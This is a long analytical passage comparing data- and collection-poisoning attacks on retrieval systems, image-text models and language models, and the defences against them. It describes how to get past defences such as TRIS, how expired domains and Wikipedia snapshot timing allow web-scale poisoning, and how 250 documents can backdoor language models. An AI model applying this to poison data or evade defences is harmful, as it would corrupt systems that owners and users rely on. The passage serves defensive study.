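RAGPart splits each document into five fragments, computes an embedding for each, and averages the embeddings in every possible group of three. This gives ten versions of each document. RAGPart searches each set of versions separately and returns the documents that appear in the most result lists. Suppose every fragment of a genuine document scores 4 for a question, while a planted document has one poisoned fragment that scores 10 and four others that score 0. Any group containing the poisoned fragment averages 3.3, so the planted document never beats the genuine one. With two poisoned fragments, the planted document would average 6.7, but only in the three groups out of ten that contain both.

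After retrieval, RAGMask hides a few tokens of each document at a time and measures how far the document's similarity to the question falls. If hiding some tokens causes a large drop, RAGMask removes them, then ranks the documents again.

The table shows results on Natural Questions. A search succeeds if it returns at least one correct document, and an attack succeeds if the search returns at least one planted document. The attack is the researchers' own AdvRAGgen, which rewrites a document in fluent language to suit the question.

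| Retriever | Successful searches: no defence → RAGPart / RAGMask | Successful attacks: no defence → RAGPart / RAGMask |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% → 54% / 69% | 91% → 6% / 8% |
| ANCE | 55% → 18% / 35% | 79% → 3% / 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% → 76% / 80% | 81% → 7% / 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% → 49% / 59% | 70% → 5% / 7% |

Both defences stop most attacks, but their drawbacks are much larger than Pathmanathan and colleagues' phrase "minimal drop" suggests. With ANCE, two-thirds of the searches that used to succeed fail under RAGPart. RAGPart also stores ten embeddings per document, so an index the size of Karpukhin and colleagues' would grow from 65 to about 650 gigabytes.

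RAGMask's two columns aren't quite comparable, because it hid one token at a time in the ordinary searches and ten at a time in the attacks. In a separate test on financial questions, which used the same setting for both, RAGMask cut attack success from 95% to 7%, while successful searches fell from 74% to 66%. With a more tolerant setting, successful searches stayed at 73%, but 28% of attacks succeeded.

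Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs documents to defeat RAGPart. They argue that such an attack would need unusually long embeddings, which are hard to produce and easy to detect. But on Contriever, HotFlip had already produced embeddings five times the normal length, so they may not be very hard to produce, though detection might still work.

Neither defence can stop a document that is relevant but false. A page that gives Berlin as the capital of France is still about the capital of France, so a good retriever should return it. A later part of the system has to check the claim.

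### Checking what the document says

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks on the 50 documents that a retriever returns.

- *A second model.* A different embedding model sorts the documents into three clusters, and the system keeps the largest.
- *Copied questions.* The system discards a document if its opening words overlap too much with the question.
- *Known facts.* A language model answers the question from memory and rejects documents that clearly contradict its answer.

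The first two checks reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG's simple version from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. The check for copied questions accounted for most of the reduction, and by itself lowered the success rate on Natural Questions to 4%.

An attacker can defeat that check by rephrasing the question. When Munir and colleagues tried this, nearly all the planted documents still reached the top 50. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence and 32% with the first two checks. The third check lowered this to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds to each search. White-box attacks were harder to stop. They succeeded about 74% of the time without a defence, 53% with the first two checks and 28% with the first and third.

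The third check has a more basic limitation, because it relies on the language model knowing the answer. In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training data ended, the check abstained every time. People often add retrieval to supply facts the model doesn't know, and the check can't protect those.

Munir and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows which second model the system uses. Such an attacker could try to get planted documents into the largest cluster, which might be easy when the system retrieves few documents. With only five retrieved documents, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time despite the defence. Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering.

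The effectiveness of TrustRAG, an older defence, also depends on the attack. TrustRAG clusters retrieved documents and resolves conflicts between them. Zhang and colleagues found that it cut PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%, the best result among the seven defences they tested. It also lowered accuracy from 99% to 82% in a test where the attack itself had no effect. But when Nie and colleagues tested TrustRAG against CRCP on the same question set, CRCP still succeeded 69% to 79% of the time. Across all three question sets and four defences, CRCP succeeded 65% to 86% of the time, even though it was designed to target chunking and reranking, not those defences.

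### Why these defences don't repair a poisoned model

These defences are designed to detect bad documents, but a poisoned model can return bad results from a collection of genuine ones. Suppose poisoned training pairs have trained a text retriever to return passages about aeroplanes for questions about sheep. RAGPart would average the fragments of an aeroplane passage, but the model may well place those fragments near questions about sheep too. RAGMask would find no short run of words responsible for the match if the whole passage is about aeroplanes.

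TRIS would keep the largest cluster, which could consist entirely of aeroplane passages. Its language model would probably not reject them, since a passage about wing design doesn't contradict anything about sheep. Munir and colleagues explicitly exclude training-set poisoning from the attacks TRIS is meant to stop. Deleting the top results wouldn't help either, because the next aeroplane passages would take their place.

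An operator who has a clean copy of the same model can tell which kind of attack happened by searching the same collection with it. If the bad results disappear, the fault is in the model, and the operator needs to clean the training set and retrain. If they remain, the operator should look for planted documents. A different model would be a less reliable test. HotFlip passages usually stop working on other retrievers, so the bad results could disappear even if the original model was never poisoned.

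### Poisoned database indexes

In one kind of database, planting data and poisoning the model are the same act. A *learned index* keeps its keys, such as customer numbers, in order and fits a model that predicts each key's position. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) showed how added keys can make these predictions less accurate. If the keys are 10, 20, 30 and 40, a straight line predicts positions 1 to 4 exactly. If an attacker adds 11, 12 and 13 before the operator fits the model, the last three original keys move to positions 5, 6 and 7, and no straight line fits all seven keys. The database still finds the right record by searching around the predicted position, but the lookup is slower. With a single line, the attack raised the mean squared error up to 100-fold, and the system might have to check up to ten times as many memory locations.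 In a larger two-stage index, the overall error rose up to 300-fold, and that of one component model up to 3,000-fold. Kornaropoulos and colleagues measured errors instead of lookup times because the optimised code for the original learned index was not public. To restore the index's speed, the operator would have to delete the extra keys and refit the model.

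## Which attack works best against the same system, and what does each require?

Triggerless poisoning has worked far better than backdoors when an attacker wants to change one search and can poison very little of the training set. Backdoors work about as well with up to ten times as much poison, and they affect any query that contains the trigger.

Li and colleagues ran PADHASH and two backdoors, BadNets and BadHash, against the same hashing models, which all used a ResNet50 network and 64-bit codes. They counted an attack as successful if more than 30% of the top results came from the unwanted category.

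| Dataset and hashing method | Poisoned share of training set | BadNets | BadHash | PADHASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, CSQ | 0.05% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 78.2% |
| | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | not reported |
| | 0.5% | 88.0% | 82.6% | not reported |
| ImageNet100, DPN | 0.05% | 0.5% | 20.2% | 82.6% |
| | 0.1% | 1.6% | 63.7% | not reported |
| | 0.5% | 97.6% | 95.2% | not reported |
| MS-COCO, CSQ | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 82.6% |
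| | 0.2% | 32.0% | 86.0% | not reported |
| MS-COCO, DPN | 0.1% | 6.6% | 1.3% | 66.7% |
| | 0.2% | 24.8% | 84.0% | not reported |

The backdoors appear to need a minimum number of poisoned images. On MS-COCO, BadHash almost never worked with 100 poisoned images and worked about 85% of the time with 200. On ImageNet100 with CSQ, it failed with 130 images and usually succeeded with 650, but no number in between was tested.

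PADHASH has no results at the higher poisoning rates, so the table doesn't show which attack works best there. On ImageNet100 with DPN, both backdoors reached more than 95% with 650 poisoned images, well above PADHASH's 82.6% with 65. More poisoned images might not close that gap, since PADHASH's success on CIFAR-10 levelled off above a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

### Poisoning only the labels

Li and colleagues also tested the Clean-Image Backdoor, a 2022 attack that changes the labels of training images but not their pixels. The attacker doesn't need to alter queries either, so the attack resembles triggerless poisoning despite its name. One version adds a label to MS-COCO images that already have three particular labels. The other relabels images with label 1 as label 0.

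| Poisoned share of training set | Label added (CSQ / DPN) | Label replaced (CSQ / DPN) | PADHASH (CSQ / DPN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% / 1.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% | not reported |
| 0.1% | 0.6% / 1.1% | 5.8% / 3.6% | 79.3% / 66.7% |
| 1% | 0.6% / 1.1% | 44.4% / 41.2% | not reported |
| 2% | 0.6% / 1.1% | 0.6% / 0.8% | not reported |

Adding a label had no effect, probably because the image contains nothing of the new category for the model to learn from. The success rate is the same to one decimal place at every poisoning rate, which is odd because separately trained models usually differ a little.

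Replacing a label worked better, but success fell almost to zero when the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 2%. Li and colleagues explain that the codes of the two categories had moved so close together that searches returned a mixture of both. The model had become worse at telling the categories apart, but the attack counted as a failure because success required 30% unwanted results. When the researchers lowered that threshold to 10%, the success rate at 2% poisoning was 76.2% on CSQ and 73.2% on DPN.

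### Was the comparison with backdoors fair?

The comparison changed how BadHash works. Hu and colleagues define its poisoned set so that every image keeps its original label. In their experiments, they describe adding poisoned samples "with the target label", which fits that definition if the images really belong to the target category. Gao and colleagues also tested BadHash with correct labels. But Li and colleagues picked training images at random, changed their labels to category 42, and listed BadHash among the attacks that need changed labels.

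This could have helped or hurt BadHash. Wrong labels usually make a backdoor easier to plant, but BadHash's generator was built to obscure an image's real category, which is most useful when the label is correct. The table therefore doesn't show how the published version of BadHash would have performed.

The lowest poisoning rate also puts the backdoors at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues' version of BadHash worked fairly well with about 60 poisoned images, which made up more than half of the target category. Li and colleagues' test used a similar number, 65, but these were only about 5% of the category. The BadNets trigger was also small, at 8 pixels wide. Gao and colleagues used a 24-pixel patch, which has nine times the area, and found that larger triggers made every attack they tested stronger.

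BadNets and BadHash rank differently from study to study. Li and colleagues found that BadNets did slightly better at 0.5%, but in Hu and colleagues' tests, BadHash's t-MAP was about 40 points higher, even though BadNets used at least five times as much poison. In Gao and colleagues' tests, BadNets was almost perfect when it could use wrong labels and more poison, but three other backdoors with the same advantages scored between 6% and 21%.

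Hashing attacks also tend to do best in the papers that introduced them. PADHASH, BadHash and DarkHash each came first in theirs, and CIBA came first among the attacks with correct labels in its own. Researchers naturally spend more time tuning their own attack than a rival's. PADHASH's lead at 0.05% is probably too large for tuning alone to explain, but smaller leads deserve less trust.

### The cost of each target query

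PADHASH's 65 poisoned images work for only one photograph, while a backdoor's 650 work for any photograph that carries the trigger. If the attacker can't reuse poisoned images across targets, the number needed on ImageNet100 grows as follows.

| Target queries | PADHASH images needed | Share of original training set | Relative to an average category | BadHash images at the rate that worked on CSQ |
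|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0.05% | 5% | 650 |
| 10 | 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 650 |
| 100 | 6,500 | 5% | 500% | 650 |

PADHASH needs fewer images than BadHash for one target and the same number for ten. The two attacks may need equal numbers at fewer than ten targets, because BadHash might work on CSQ with fewer than 650 images. On MS-COCO, 200 images are enough for either two PADHASH targets or a working BadHash backdoor.

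For 100 targets, PADHASH would need 6,500 images, five times as many as the unwanted category originally contained. An owner would probably notice that, unless the attacker sent different targets to different categories. Preparing the images would be easier than hiding them, taking just over an hour at Li and colleagues' speed of about 100 a minute.

These figures assume that poison for one target doesn't interfere with poison for another. Geiping and colleagues found that it does, at least in classifiers. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 for each target, but the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with four, 44% with five and 31% with six. The six-target attack therefore succeeded on fewer than two targets on average, while the four-target attack succeeded on 2.6.

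Those targets were random photographs from one category, so they had little in common. Similar targets might share poison more easily. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, a 2024 study of classifiers, prepared poison against several views of the same object, and success rose when the attacker knew more views. Li and colleagues tested damaged copies of a single photograph, but not attacks on several photographs at once. On CIFAR-10, when they added noise to the target photograph, success rose from 69% to 70% on CSQ and from 76% to 81% on DPN. With JPEG compression, it was 65% on CSQ and 77% on DPN. One set of poisoned images can therefore work on the copies of a photograph that circulate online, including those that websites have compressed.

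The table leaves out the effort needed to get a trigger into every query. An attacker who wants to affect 100 photographs that other people already have may find it easier to plant 6,500 poisoned images than to alter 100 searches.

### Why success rates from different studies can't be ranked

Even within Li and colleagues' comparison, success rates can measure different things. PADHASH's 78.2% is the share of attempts that worked, and each attempt requires new poisoned images and a newly trained model. BadHash's 82.6% is presumably the share of triggered photographs for which a poisoned model returned unwanted images. If a backdoor fails on one photograph, the attacker can try another immediately, but after a failed PADHASH attack, the attacker has to prepare more poisoned images and wait for the owner to retrain the model.

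Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report attack success on the hardest targets instead of an average over random ones, but an attacker who can choose targets will care more about the easiest.

The criteria also differ across studies. Hu and colleagues report t-MAP over the top 1,000 results, which increases as each unwanted image ranks higher and has no threshold for success. A backdoor that always ranked one unwanted image near the top would score 100% by the top-20 criterion in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, but fail every time by Li and colleagues' test.

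Poisoning rates are also hard to compare. In *TROPT* (2026), ten passages planted in a collection of about 8 million appeared in the top results for 72% to 76% of queries about Harry Potter. In *RAGuard* (2026), an attack that poisoned 10% of the collection succeeded only 10.1% of the time on Natural Questions. The poisoning rate in *RAGuard* was about 80,000 times higher, but the passages in *TROPT* were optimised for a single subject.

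The number of queries can matter just as much. *RAGuard* counts success only over queries it classes as attackable, and each test had between 33 and 190 of these. At 5% poisoning, attack success was 6.1% on an ordinary retriever and 9.1% on one trained to resist attacks. Those percentages match two and three out of 33, so a single query may account for the defence's apparent harm.

Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed standard test conditions for classifiers, but retrieval has no commonly used equivalent. A fair test would train the attacks on the same data, give every attacker the same number of images, and report results for several numbers of target queries.

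### What each attack requires

The choice of attack usually depends less on success rates than on what the attacker can reach.

| | Triggerless poisoning | Backdoor | Adversarial query | Collection poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of access | Training set | Training set or model file | Query | Searched collection |
| Time of attack | Before or during training | Before or during training, or when the victim installs an altered model | At search time | Before the search, with no retraining needed |
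| Who must act at search time | Anyone who uses the target query | Anyone whose query contains the trigger, deliberately or by accident | Someone who submits the altered query | Anyone whose query matches the planted item |
| Reach | Usually one query for each set of poison | Any query with the trigger | The altered query | From one question to a whole subject, or more on weak retrievers |
| Persistence | Until the owner replaces the poisoned model | Until the owner replaces the poisoned model | Ends with the search | Until the owner removes the item |
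| Repair | Remove the poison and retrain | Remove the poison and retrain, or restore a clean model file | None needed, though the system can reject such queries | Delete the item and update the index |

*SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned training data, also distinguishes the lasting effects of poisoning from the temporary effect of an altered input.

Of the three attacks, backdoors give the attacker the widest choice of access. For image-text models, publishing poisoned pairs is more realistic than releasing a poisoned model, according to *BadCLIP++*, because large web datasets are hard to clean.

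### Could an attacker get data into the training set?

Most poisoning studies assume that the attacker can add data to the training set. If a service trains on images that its users upload, the attacker can upload some. Models trained on web data are harder to target, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which pages someone will collect.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways around this problem. The first relies on how many image datasets are distributed. They are only lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone training on one has to download the images. An attacker can buy an expired domain that hosted an image and serve a different image at the same address.

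For $60 a year, researchers could have controlled roughly 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, they bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000 in total.

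The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by training a CLIP-type model on a private copy of LAION-400M. They picked ten photographs and a wrong label for each, such as "apple". For each photograph, they found 1,000 images whose captions contained the label and replaced them with copies of the photograph. The model then gave six of the ten photographs the wrong label. In the same training run, they used captions marked as unsafe to try to make a filter flag ten harmless photographs, and it flagged nine.

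Each set of 1,000 images was 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each group of ten photographs cost no more than $1,000. One model's training data contained 20 sets of poison, and 15 of them worked, which is more encouraging for an attacker with several targets than Geiping and colleagues' tests. But the attack put copies of the target photograph in the training set, which PADHASH doesn't need, and the researchers measured classification instead of ranked search results.

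Expired domains might suit PADHASH as well. An attacker could look for captions that mention the unwanted category and serve slightly altered pictures of it, so every caption would stay correct. Even if PADHASH always needed 0.05% of the training set, an attacker could have bought domains hosting that share of LAION-400M for $1,000. It would be hard, though, to find about 200,000 images of one category on those domains. Software that resizes images as it downloads them might also damage the pixel changes.

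The second method applies to text. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month, and many training sets use these instead of the live site. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker who edits a page just before its turn can get the edit into the snapshot. Editors usually remove vandalism from the live page within minutes, but the edit stays in the snapshot. If a retriever searches Wikipedia, the same edit would also poison its collection, but it would corrupt the model only if somebody paired the passage with a question for training.

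These prices and opportunities date from 2022 and 2023. Six of the ten datasets later adopted checks that detect changed files, but three large datasets released after the first version of the study had none. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still calls attacks on web-scale training data "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

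### Has anyone done it outside a laboratory?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions. It belonged to a domain reseller and returned an advertisement for every image. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M.

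This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. More than 4 million LAION domains hosted at least one changed image, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand. They also looked for just one method of attack, in two datasets, in 2022. Their search would not have found someone who uploaded poisoned pictures to a shop or a photo-sharing site. A successful triggerless attack would be especially hard to discover, because it might change the results of only a single search.

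### Would 250 examples be enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker may not need to poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random words, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

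The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in the other, it made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests.

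Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor in the German-switching models, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training. An owner therefore can't assume that a few rounds of clean training will remove it.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents it as a general finding that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful, noting that the 250-document attack only produced gibberish and that the models were much smaller than the leading ones.

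Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a retriever. The closest evidence is Carlini and Terzis's backdoor in image-text models, where the same number of poisoned pairs worked about equally well in small and large training sets. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, reports that contrastive models often need far fewer poisoned examples than models trained on labels. Most text retrievers are trained with a contrastive loss, so a small and fairly constant number of poisoned examples might be enough to backdoor them too.

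There is reason to expect something different, though, because Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poison when a batch contained many poisoned examples. In a retriever, those examples would also serve as wrong answers for one another, which is what weakened the grammar backdoor.

Triggerless poisoning may depend more on the size of the training set than poisoning with a trigger does. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean data, so adding clean documents does little to counteract what the model has learned about it. But the target of a PADHASH attack, which uses no trigger, is an ordinary photograph of a dog. Each additional correctly labeled dog picture trains the model to group that photograph with other dogs again, so a larger training set could require more poison.

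## Which defences work against poisoned training data and backdoors?

The owner of an image search engine can stop attacks that rely on wrong captions by removing mismatched image-caption pairs before training or by training a little more on clean pairs afterwards. It is harder to find poison with correct labels or to remove a backdoor. Li and colleagues proposed three training-stage defences against PADHASH but tested none of them. Several other defences have been tried only on classifiers or on models that summarise code, so they might not protect a ranked list.

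### Removing pairs that don't match

An untampered model can help find wrong captions by measuring how poorly each caption matches its image. Yang and colleagues used one version of CLIP to check the training data for another. The cosine distance between the embeddings of a caption and its image was about 0.75 for typical correct pairs and 0.85 for typical poisoned ones, so they removed every pair with a distance above 0.80. They suggest that an owner could choose this threshold by checking a random sample of pairs by hand.

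The filter worked very well on Flickr-PASCAL, where the attack made captions about sheep retrieve images of aeroplanes. An aeroplane reached the top ten for 93.6% of sheep captions without the filter and 1.6% with it. The average number of images ahead of the first aeroplane rose from 2.2 to 49.6. If the 500 images were in random order, about 18 would come before the first of the 25 aeroplanes, so the filtered model correctly ranked aeroplanes lower than chance would.

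Ordinary search barely got worse, with the right image reaching the top ten for 97.0% of captions, compared with 97.1% for a model trained on clean data. Yang and colleagues don't report how many correct pairs the filter removed. Typical correct pairs were only 0.05 below the threshold, so the filter probably removed some, and it might remove many more from a web dataset with vague captions. The checking model also has to be clean, because a model trained on the same poisoned pairs might approve them.

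### Why correct labels get past the filter

This filter misses clean-label poison because the images match their captions or labels. A photograph of a yurt with a small patch in the corner still matches the caption "a yurt", and PADHASH's poisoned images differ from ordinary images in their category only by faint pixel changes.

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, found a similar problem with another detector. They trained CLIP models on 3 million captioned images, 1,500 of which carried a trigger meant to make the model classify images as bananas. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method that tries to identify poisoned examples and undo their effect on the model, found 65% of the poisoned images when the trigger was a visible patch and the captions didn't match the images. The method found three of the 1,500 when the patch was put only on images whose captions already mentioned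 bananas.

Even finding 65% of the poisoned images wasn't enough, because about 530 remained, and in a separate test the attack succeeded 95% of the time with 75 poisoned images. With Anti-Backdoor Learning, the wrong-caption attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

Filtering out captions that read unnaturally could make the poisoning worse, because it would tend to remove genuine captions first. Yao and colleagues found that the captions written by ToxicTextCLIP had an average perplexity of 409, compared with 755 for the original web captions. But ToxicTextCLIP's captions describe the wrong category for their images, so comparing captions with images might catch many of them.

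### Looking for examples that stand out

The owner can also compare each training example with the others. A nearest-neighbour check discards any image whose closest neighbours, measured by embedding, mostly have a different label. This is most promising against attacks that push poisoned images away from their own category, as CIBA does with its yurts. Li and colleagues suggest that clustering might also reveal PADHASH's images. But PADHASH changes pixels to match a gradient, so the altered images may still have embeddings close to those of ordinary images in their category.

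*Spectral signatures*, a method first developed for image classifiers, looks for a direction in which the embeddings of poisoned examples differ from the rest. It finds the direction in which all the embeddings vary most, then scores each example by its squared distance from the average embedding along that direction. The owner discards the examples with the highest scores.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Four clean examples are at (1, 0), four are at (−1, 0), and two poisoned ones share a trigger that puts them at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1). The variance is 0.8 along the first direction and 4 along the second, so the method scores each example by its squared distance from the average along the second. Each clean example is one unit away and scores 1, while each poisoned example is four units away and scores 16.

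The method can fail when few examples are poisoned. If only 1% of a large dataset is poisoned in the same way, the variance is about 1 along the first direction and about 0.25 along the second. The method then picks the first direction, where the poisoned examples don't stand out. Using several directions instead of one can solve this.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models that write short summaries of code. The triggers were code changes that don't affect what a function does. Some were always the same, some varied at random, and some were adapted to the surrounding code. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after the researchers removed suspicious examples and retrained the model.

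| Trigger | Poisoned share of training set | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Random | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Random | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The usual setting uses ten directions and removes 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker poisoned, but the owner wouldn't know how many were poisoned. The best setting did much better in several cases, but the researchers chose it for each attack after seeing the results of 28 settings.

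The poisoning rate had a large effect on which settings worked. At 1%, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average when the method used ten or more directions, and 98% when it used three or fewer. This fits the two-number example. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the margins of error.

Le and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a setting without retraining the model each time. The share of the remaining examples that were clean was the best guide, and it predicted attack success much better than the share of poison removed. Calculating either share requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so this will help researchers more than owners.

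Even the good results at 1% didn't carry over to every model. On the newer Qwen2.5-Coder, the fixed trigger still worked 100% of the time, whether the method used 10 or 50 directions. Using 50 directions lowered the success rate of the random trigger from 100% to 50% and that of the adapted trigger from 25% to 12.5%.

Applying this to search raises further problems. Text retrievers usually train on pairs without class labels, so the owner might have to examine the whole training set at once, where poison makes up a smaller share than it would in one category. A hashing model has categories, and PADHASH's 65 images would make up about 5% of their category on ImageNet100. But those images share no trigger, so they may not stand out in any single direction.

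### Changing how the model trains

Li and colleagues also propose adding noise to the training images and cropping them at random, which might destroy the attacker's fine pixel changes. Stronger noise and heavier cropping would also remove more of the detail that the model needs.

The closest test is by Bansal and colleagues, though it concerns backdoors in image classification. They trained CLIP models to match images with captions, as usual, but also to give each image and each caption an embedding close to that of a randomly altered copy. The three attacks that used wrong captions still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. But the success rate of the attack that added a patch to images with correct captions fell from 83.6% to 0.01%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 19.3% to 18.5%.

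A likely reason is that an image with a correct caption actually shows a banana, so the model can learn to recognise the fruit if random changes make the patch unreliable. It can't do this when the caption is wrong, because the image contains no banana. This is one result on one kind of trigger, but it suggests that random changes are worth testing properly against clean-label attacks on search.

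RoCLIP and SafeCLIP also change training. RoCLIP pairs each image with the most similar caption from a pool instead of its own, which can separate a poisoned image from its caption. SafeCLIP first trains the image and text encoders separately. It then divides the image-caption pairs into safe and suspicious ones by how similar the image and caption are, and limits the influence of the suspicious pairs.

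Training a text retriever without near misses, the wrong passages that look almost right, weakens the grammar backdoor but makes ordinary search less accurate. When Long and colleagues trained retrievers on WebQuestions, the version without near misses ranked the right passage in the top five for 51.1% of clean queries, compared with 59.7% for the version with them.

### Training many models and taking a vote

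Li and colleagues' third proposal is *bagging*, in which the owner trains many models on different random samples of the training set and combines their answers. If each sample is small enough, most of the models are trained without any poisoned data.

For a classifier, this can give a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned images look like. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images and each model trains on 100 images drawn at random. The chance that a model sees no poison is

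(1 − 100/50,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

Suppose too that 90% of models trained only on clean images would label a particular photograph "dog". Then about 82% × 90% = 74% of all the models vote for "dog", even if every model that saw poison votes for something else. The attacker can't change the result. (With a limited number of models, the owner also has to allow for chance.)

If each model trains on 500 images instead, only 37% of the models train on no poisoned images, and the guaranteed share of votes for "dog" falls to 33%. The attack might still fail, but the owner can no longer be sure. Larger samples therefore weaken the guarantee, though they make individual models more accurate. With ten categories, 100 images is only about ten per category, and a network trained from scratch on so few is unlikely to reach the 90% assumed above.

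The samples have to be small. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, gradient matching still worked after they deleted half the training data, so training each model on half the images would probably give very little protection.

A search engine returns a list instead of a label, so it needs another way to combine the models. Separately trained models can give the same image quite different codes, so averaging them would make little sense. Each model could instead return its own list, and an image would get one vote for each list it appears on.

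Voting across models can fail even when most models are clean. Suppose the collection contains 1,000 dog images, and 100 models each vote for 40 images in response to a dog photograph. If 82 models are clean and their 3,280 votes are spread evenly over the dog images, each gets about three votes. The 18 poisoned models could all vote for the same 40 unwanted images, giving each of them 18 votes, so the unwanted images would fill the top 40.

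Real models would agree more than this about which dogs are closest, but a guarantee would require proof of how much they agree. The models could first vote on the category, and the system could then return only images from the winning one. That would protect the category of the results but not their order, and it would require a label for every stored image. Every search would also have to run the query through 100 models, and the owner would have to store 100 codes for each image.

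### Fine-tuning on clean data

If the model is already poisoned, the owner can train it further on clean data. Yang and colleagues did this with clean pairs from Visual Genome. After 50 training steps of 128 pairs each, or about 6,400 pairs in total, the share of sheep captions with an aeroplane in their top ten results fell from 93.6% to 3.2%.

After longer fine-tuning, the correct image appeared in the top ten results for 95.4% of ordinary Flickr-PASCAL captions, compared with 97.1% for the clean model. Ordinary search improved on COCO. After five passes through the clean data, the attack still succeeded 47.2% of the time at the highest learning rate tested, but less than 5% of the time at the two lower rates.

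Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning barely affected a backdoor. After ten passes through 100,000 clean pairs, the visible patch still worked 99.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

The results are compatible because clean data counters one attack more directly than the other. Clean captions about sheep come with pictures of sheep, which directly corrects the link to aeroplanes. But clean images don't contain the backdoor's patch, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. Yang and colleagues' model had also learned from 400 million pairs before the attack, so fine-tuning may have helped restore those earlier associations.

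CleanCLIP, Bansal and colleagues' defence, also compares training examples with randomly altered copies of themselves during fine-tuning. This trains the image encoder partly on images alone, which weakens the link between the trigger and the word "banana". The table shows how often the models classified triggered images as bananas.

| Trigger | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
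| Visible patch, wrong captions | 99.9% | 99.8% | 10.5% |
| Faint blended pattern, wrong captions | 99.5% | 99.0% | 9.8% |
| Slight warping, wrong captions | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| Visible patch, correct captions | 83.6% | 70.1% | 11.1% |

CleanCLIP lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training only on the altered copies, without matching images to captions, removed the backdoors even more thoroughly but lowered accuracy from about 19% to between 11% and 13%.

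CleanCLIP needs a lot of data that the owner knows to be clean, and the source of that data matters. With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the visible patch still worked 50.3% of the time. When the 100,000 pairs came from COCO instead of the original dataset, the patch worked 29.3% of the time and accuracy fell to 15.0%.

CleanCLIP also helped on the much stronger public CLIP model. Bansal and colleagues planted a backdoor in that model by fine-tuning it, then applied CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs. The attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 17.0%, and the model's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.0%.

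Retraining only the image encoder on 50,000 labelled images worked even better, reducing every attack's success rate to 0.2% or less. But this trains the encoder for a fixed list of categories, so its embeddings might no longer match those of the text encoder. This defence would probably work poorly for a search engine that takes typed descriptions.

### When the trigger is in the text

CleanCLIP did much worse in Yao and colleagues' tests, where the trigger was in the caption instead of the image. The table gives their results on Conceptual Captions. The first row shows how often photographs were misclassified, and the other two show how often a search with a triggered caption returned an image of a boat first.

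| ToxicTextCLIP attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggerless, one target photograph | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| Backdoor, word trigger | 92.7% | 48.2% | 29.7% | 90.7% |
| Backdoor, sentence trigger | 98.7% | 91.2% | 61.0% | 86.6% |

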